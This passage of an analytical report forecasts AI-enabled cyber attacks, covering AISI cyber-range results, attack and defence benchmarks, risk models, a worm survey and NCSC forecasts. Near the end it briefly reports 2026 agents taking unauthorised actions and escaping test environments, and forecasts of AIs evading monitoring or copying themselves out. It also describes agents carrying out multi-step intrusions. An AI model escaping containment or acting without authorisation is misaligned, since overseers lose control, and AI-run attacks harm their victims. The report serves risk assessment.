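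The lack of defenders matters nearly as much, because agents were not penalized for being easy to detect. Irregular's evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that evasion is a weakness. On short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The gains were larger on simulated network attacks (100% against 94%) and on finding and using vulnerabilities (100% against 85%). Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI tested different targets, so both findings can be right.

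The results may also understate the models' abilities for other reasons. AISI regards them as a minimum and thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### What the model added and what the budget added

Comparisons that change only the model or only the compute budget give a rough estimate of how much each contributes to performance. The step counts are averages on The Last Ones.

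| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, 18 months apart | 10 million tokens | 1.7 to 9.8 steps |
| 10 million to 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6 | 9.8 to 16 steps |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, two months apart | 100 million tokens | 16 to 22 steps |

At the average pace of progress over those 18 months, a tenfold increase in budget helped as much as about 14 months of new models. Mythos Preview then brought the same gain in two months at the same budget. From GPT-4o with 10 million tokens to Mythos Preview with 100 million, the average rose by about 20 steps, about 6 from the larger budget and about 14 from better models.

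The split between model and budget depends on which model is used to measure the budget's effect. AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, but older models generally gained less from large budgets, so the budget's share would probably be smaller if measured with GPT-4o. It could be larger with Mythos Preview. Better models are better partly because they can use more tokens well, and no single split accounts for that.

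The new ability on Zero Energy came from the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had already allowed on The Last Ones in April. GPT-5.6 Sol might have made more progress with a much larger budget, but the results don't show that it would have finished. A large token budget was still necessary. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. A limit of 2.5 million would almost certainly have stopped them all, since even the fastest run used about 22 million tokens, assuming the same price per token as in the median run.

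GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the same result as GPT-6 Astra for 39% of the cost and in 36% of the time. Once a model completes a range in every attempt, its successor's improvement may show mainly in cost and speed, which the success rate does not measure.

### Attack and defence

Extra compute may not help attackers and defenders equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on both kinds of work under spending limits. The attack test was Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with three attempts at each. The defence test was a public exercise from the software company Splunk, in which the agent searches a fictional company's records to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection.

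The clearest comparison is for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model:

| Work | Spending limit per task | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | $0.80 to $2.10 | 76.1% to 86.4% | 25 |
| Defence | $2.10 to $4.20 | 73.0% to 73.9% | 3 |

On defence, the model made 11% more tool calls when the limit doubled, but its score rose by less than one point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% with 4,450 at the lower limit. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defence depends more on choosing the right searches than on having more compute for reasoning. This fits AISI's view that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work, because a wrong lead in the records may look as plausible as the right one.

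The size of the difference is uncertain. The defence test started at the limit where the attack test stopped, so it could have missed gains from smaller budgets. The attack figures come from one set of runs, rescored as if the limit had been lower, while the defence test raised the limit directly. The agents could make only a few searches of the web and outside databases per question, however much money they had left. The exercise is also old and public, and some models answered a substantial share of its questions without any tools, probably from memory. A larger budget can't improve answers a model already knows.

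Safeguards distorted the attack scores of the strongest models much more. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% and scored 9.4%. GPT-5.5 refused only seven and scored 94.1%. Most of the challenges it solved cost less than the lower spending limit, so a higher limit would have helped that model little either.

Besides investigating incidents, defenders can look for weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does, which takes many of the skills that cyber ranges measure. AISI tried this on its own infrastructure, and one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other people's work and data. The tokens for that discovery cost less than £150, and those for the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have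 missed it. Larger budgets should help with this kind of search, as they do on the ranges, because the agent can test whether each step works.

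## Forecasting AI-enabled cyber attacks when the trend is uncertain

A forecast of what AI agents can do is only one part of a forecast of attacks. Damage also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much each success costs the victim. Risk analysts usually multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = N × A × P × D

Expected annual harm is N × A × P × D, where N is the number of attackers, A is how many attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average harm per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $0.5 million. The expected harm is then $10 million a year. If AI lets each attacker make 10 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 6%, the expected harm triples to $30 million.

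Errors multiply too. If each of the four factors could be half or double its estimated value, and the errors were independent, the result could be wrong by about a factor of four. The $10 million estimate would then become a range of about $2.5 million to $40 million. If all four errors were in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 16.

### Risk models tied to benchmark scores

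Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind and linked them to AI benchmark scores. The lead authors work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method. Researchers choose attack scenarios and estimate the harm attackers would cause without AI. Experts then give ranges for how much each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI with a given benchmark score. A computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

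The nine scenarios range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every step, so small improvements at each step compound. An attack with nine steps and a 74% chance of success at each succeeds about 7% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 80%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time.

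The most detailed scenario is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand payment. In it, groups of about ten people target small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 such groups would each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of attacks would succeed, and each success would cause $0.8 million of harm, for a total of $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, that is roughly $600 million, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for ransoms paid worldwide in 2024.

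To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities that companies had paid researchers to find. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value and a level of confidence, discussed the answers in a workshop and then revised them. The ransomware scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

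They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, with these results:

| Estimate | AI the attackers use | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Best of autumn 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Criminal groups | Solves the hardest test tasks | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attacks per group per year | Best of autumn 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Attacks per group per year | Solves the hardest test tasks | 72 | 250 | 712 |
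| Harm per year | Best of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Harm per year | Solves the hardest test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Several years of AI progress are estimated to roughly double the most likely harm. But even with the AI of autumn 2025, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one, so the uncertainty about criminals and victims is much larger than the estimated effect of better AI.

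The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

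In seven of the nine scenarios, the models show more harm with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, they show less. The rationale generated by the simulated experts was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the decrease is an artefact, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than the original estimates and cut off the most harmful outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful.

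The link to benchmarks is also weak in places. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the size of ransoms, although they doubt that ransoms depend much on either benchmark. Cybench is also nearly saturated. The model used to represent the best AI of autumn 2025 had solved 55% of its tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% in 2026. Once a benchmark saturates, a risk model tied to it can't reflect further progress.

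### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

AI developers have set thresholds at which a model's cyber abilities require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of California, Berkeley, found that many of these thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about harm. Meta was an exception because it defines its thresholds by outcomes such as large-scale fraud.

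Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities, and the probability of each quantity depends on the ones pointing to it. New evidence about one quantity, such as benchmark results, expert judgement or reports of real attacks, can change the probabilities of the others. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks for their nine scenarios.

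The invented example above shows how such a network could inform a threshold. Suppose that harm will be $30 million a year if a new model substantially helps attackers and $10 million if it doesn't, and that analysts put the chance that it helps at 30%. The expected harm is $16 million. They then run a test that a helpful model passes 90% of the time and an unhelpful one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it helps rises to

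0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

and the expected harm rises to about $23 million. If the company has promised extra safeguards above $20 million, the test result triggers them.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An analyst who began at 10% would reach 33% after the same test, with an expected harm of $17 million, below the threshold. One who began at 50% would reach 82% and $26 million. A Bayesian network makes clear that the two analysts disagree about the starting probability and not about the test, but it doesn't settle who is right. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with AI-assisted phishing and do not propose a single definitive threshold.

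### The worm survey

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers a much rarer and more damaging kind of attack. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and the paper focuses on worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worst-case versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours.

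Both worms relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Attackers used them within two months. Halstead and Righetti infer that the hardest part of building such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", which spreads without user action, gives the attacker high privileges and works against widely used software. Most respondents to their survey agreed. If AI made elite exploits easy to develop, many more people could launch worms. Individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, before security improved.

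The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey between July 2025 and January 2026. Each wave had between 17 and 21 respondents, some security experts and others forecasters with strong records. Halstead and Righetti asked them to estimate the risk in 2026 under two assumptions. The first was that AI did not improve further. The second was that a study at the end of 2025 had found that access to frontier models let 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the models, without safeguards.

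Under the second assumption, respondents' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. That is more than NotPetya cost, so respondents must have given some weight to attacks much worse than any so far. Halstead and Righetti's own risk model gives a smaller increase, of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counts only the first major worm.

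These figures are conditional. If p is the chance of such a worm without better AI, and q is the chance that AI reaches the assumed level, the overall chance is

(1 − q) × p + q × 3p = p × (1 + 2q)

If the probability of better AI, q, is 10%, the overall risk is 20% higher than without better AI, and at 50% it is twice as high. Disagreement about AI progress therefore changes the overall risk by less than the threefold headline figure suggests. That figure is also uncertain because it comes from about 20 respondents, who disagreed most about whether states would be willing to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

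The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late, because Claude Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They do not think AI has reached that level yet, because Anthropic had not released a version without strong cyber safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would reach it.

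### Three paths over a year

If returns to compute diminish or supply falls short, the time horizons of the best models will grow more slowly. Attackers would feel the effect later, because many of them can't use the best models freely. Users can remove any safeguards from open-weight models, which trail the leading closed models by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. Governments have begun to test these models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes this open-weight model's results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

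The table compares three paths for the frontier. It assumes that cyber horizons have doubled every four months so far, roughly the pace AISI measured, and that open-weight models keep reaching each level four to seven months after the frontier.

| Frontier over the next year | Growth of the frontier horizon | Growth of the open-weight horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 8-fold | 8-fold |
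| Doubles every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.0- to 5.2-fold |
| No progress | None | 2.0- to 3.4-fold |

On the second path, open-weight models improve faster than the frontier because they spend the first months catching up with progress that leading companies have already made. On the third, they improve until they match today's best closed models, then stop. An attacker who relies on open-weight models would see no effect from the halt for four to seven months.

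Longer horizons do not raise success rates in proportion. Under the logistic formula that Kwa and colleagues fitted to METR's software tasks, with a β of 0.86, a horizon that grows eightfold multiplies the odds of success about sixfold. Applied to the invented example, with its 4% success rate, 500 attempts a year and $0.5 million per success, the formula gives these results for attackers who use open-weight models:

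| Frontier over the next year | Success rate at the end | Harm per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 20% | $50 million |
| Doubles every 8 months | 12% to 15% | $30 million to $37 million |
| No progress | 7% to 11% | $18 million to $26 million |

Halving the pace of frontier progress cuts the harm by only a quarter to two fifths in the first year, and even a halt leaves it at about twice the starting level. The formula is a crude guide to real attacks. It describes tasks that differ in length, but a break-in may fail because the victim has no weakness the attacker can use. It also assumes the number of attackers and attempts stays the same, and falling prices could raise both.

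Prices can fall even without a better frontier model. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 in November. An attacker with $1,000 could afford about 6 runs now at that price, and 30 to 60 a year from now if prices fell as fast as Epoch AI expects. But if a chip shortage stalled the frontier, prices might fall more slowly, and developers of open-weight models might fall further behind because they need chips too.

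According to the Jakarta Post, AISI said in December 2026 that there was no evidence the acceleration in cyber abilities would slow down. AISI's tests can show that abilities have kept rising, but not whether developers will have the compute to keep raising them.

### What the National Cyber Security Centre expects for 2027

The NCSC has published two main sets of predictions that cover 2027. In one of them, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and intense. It expected the most important development to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers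 by 2027 if defences did not improve.

The November 2026 annual report is more alarming. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC thinks ransomware with AI-powered malware is highly likely to hit critical infrastructure by 2028. It considers China the country best placed to use AI against such targets. Richard Horne, its chief executive, warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He expects attackers to exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale rather than invent new kinds of attack. A month later, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

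The prediction about infrastructure will be hard to check because "AI-powered malware" could refer to a program partly written by a chatbot or to an agent that runs the entire operation. The NCSC also has a reason to emphasise the danger, since it wants organisations to improve their security, but it has access to secret intelligence that outside forecasters lack.

### How earlier forecasts compare with the incidents

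Incidents reported since 2025 allow a partial check of forecasts from that year. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic investigated. Early in 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into networks, wrote malware and drafted the ransom notes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 had used AI to spy on technology companies and government agencies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

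In December 2026, The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. The article gives no details of how much AI contributed. Some incidents had no human attacker. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 because agents had taken unauthorised actions.

The NCSC's 2025 assessment was right that attackers would mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports the centre's later finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. But the assessment underestimated what beginners could do with AI. It expected AI to help them, from a low base, with opportunistic information gathering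 and disruption, while the criminal who extorted 17 organisations was already doing much more.

The NCSC also judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, because skilled people would still need to be involved. GTG-1002 fits this judgement, since people still did 10% to 20% of the tactical work and chose the targets. Zero Energy casts some doubt on it, because two models completed an advanced attack on their own, although the network had no human defenders. A fully automated advanced attack on a real, defended organisation would contradict the forecast, but none of these incidents clearly meets that description.

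*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) made predictions for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It predicted that the best AI inside the leading company would score 80% on Cybench by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026, with up to ten attempts per task and at no more than the cost of human work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% in autumn 2025, well below the first prediction, but it was a public model tested under stricter rules. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% in 2026 with three attempts, which is close to the second prediction.

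Dean also predicted that by December 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a team of five top professionals 5 hours, or 25 hours of work in total. On METR's software tasks, 50% horizons are about 4 to 6 times as long as 80% horizons. If the same ratio held for hacking, AISI's 80% horizon of about 2 hours with a small token budget would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 8 to 12 hours, and its 80% horizon of about 14 hours with a large budget would correspond to about 56 to 84 hours. Dean's 25 hours falls between these ranges, so his forecast was roughly right, though it looks too high for the small budget and too low for the large one.

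Dean was probably too optimistic about containment. He put the chance that an AI could take control of enough of its developer's computers to run unmonitored work at 1% in December 2026, and the chance that an AI could copy itself outside its developer's servers at less than 1%. The escapes of 2026 were less serious than either event, because the agents got out of test environments that were easier to leave than a guarded data centre. They still show that developers' controls can fail earlier than such low probabilities suggest. Most of Dean's dramatic predictions, such as AI that matches thousands of top hackers, are for late 2027.

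National attack totals provide little evidence about AI's effect so far. ITPro reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks between September 2025 and August 2026, gave support in 337 cases, and rated 80 of them nationally significant. The totals leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and they do not show how many attackers used AI. Without that information, even a sharp rise in the next report would be weak evidence about AI's effect.

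### Why attacks may lag behind capability

Safeguards keep some attackers away from the best models. Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their estimates because determined attackers can get past them. They suggest adding a factor for the share of attackers who gain full access. In the invented example, harm is $10 million without AI help and $30 million if everyone has it. If a quarter of the attackers got past the safeguards, harm would be $15 million. Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. The NCSC likewise expected skilled criminals to get around them and sell the resulting tools to others.

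Safeguards therefore give defenders time until open-weight models catch up. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would have done the same between August and November. The lag may be longer for elite exploits, which are much harder to develop than most test tasks. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents about giving trusted defenders unrestricted access four months before an open-weight release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was long enough.

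Most capability tests don't include active defenders. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attacker at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. An agent that always finished the undefended network would then succeed only 19% of the time, since 0.95³² is 0.19. At a 10% chance per step, it would succeed 3% of the time. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evading detection, which suggests that defenders would hinder current models. Detection would matter less at organisations that don't monitor their networks, and Murray and colleagues assume that few small companies monitor theirs.

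Attackers also have reasons not to use every ability they have. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study never identified more attempts as the main source of added harm. They predicted that more attacks would attract the police and require more infrastructure, which cheaper AI doesn't provide. Criminals who already get in with stolen passwords may see little need for a frontier model. States have to consider what happens if a worm gets out of control. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world.

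Defenders can use AI too. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes an NCSC plan for AI agents that search for weaknesses in British systems and others that respond to attacks as they happen. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that the government has set aside £60 million for the plan's first phase and £70 million for a national vulnerability centre. Finding weaknesses is easier than fixing them, and Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asked whether anyone would fix what the agents find. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, another security company, warned that a wrong automated response in a hospital or factory could do as much damage as an attack.

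Defenders will also benefit unevenly. In 2025, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a widening gap between organisations that keep up and those that don't. Murray and colleagues leave defenders' responses out of their models partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. If they are right, their estimates are more realistic for the next year or two than for the longer term.

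The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports a similar view from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. He expects AI to reveal more vulnerabilities than organisations can deal with, and a "painful correction" for those that can't use AI to defend themselves, before the country ends up better off. Dean tentatively expects the balance to move toward defence during 2028. In both views, the danger is greatest while AI can already find weaknesses that many organisations have not yet fixed.
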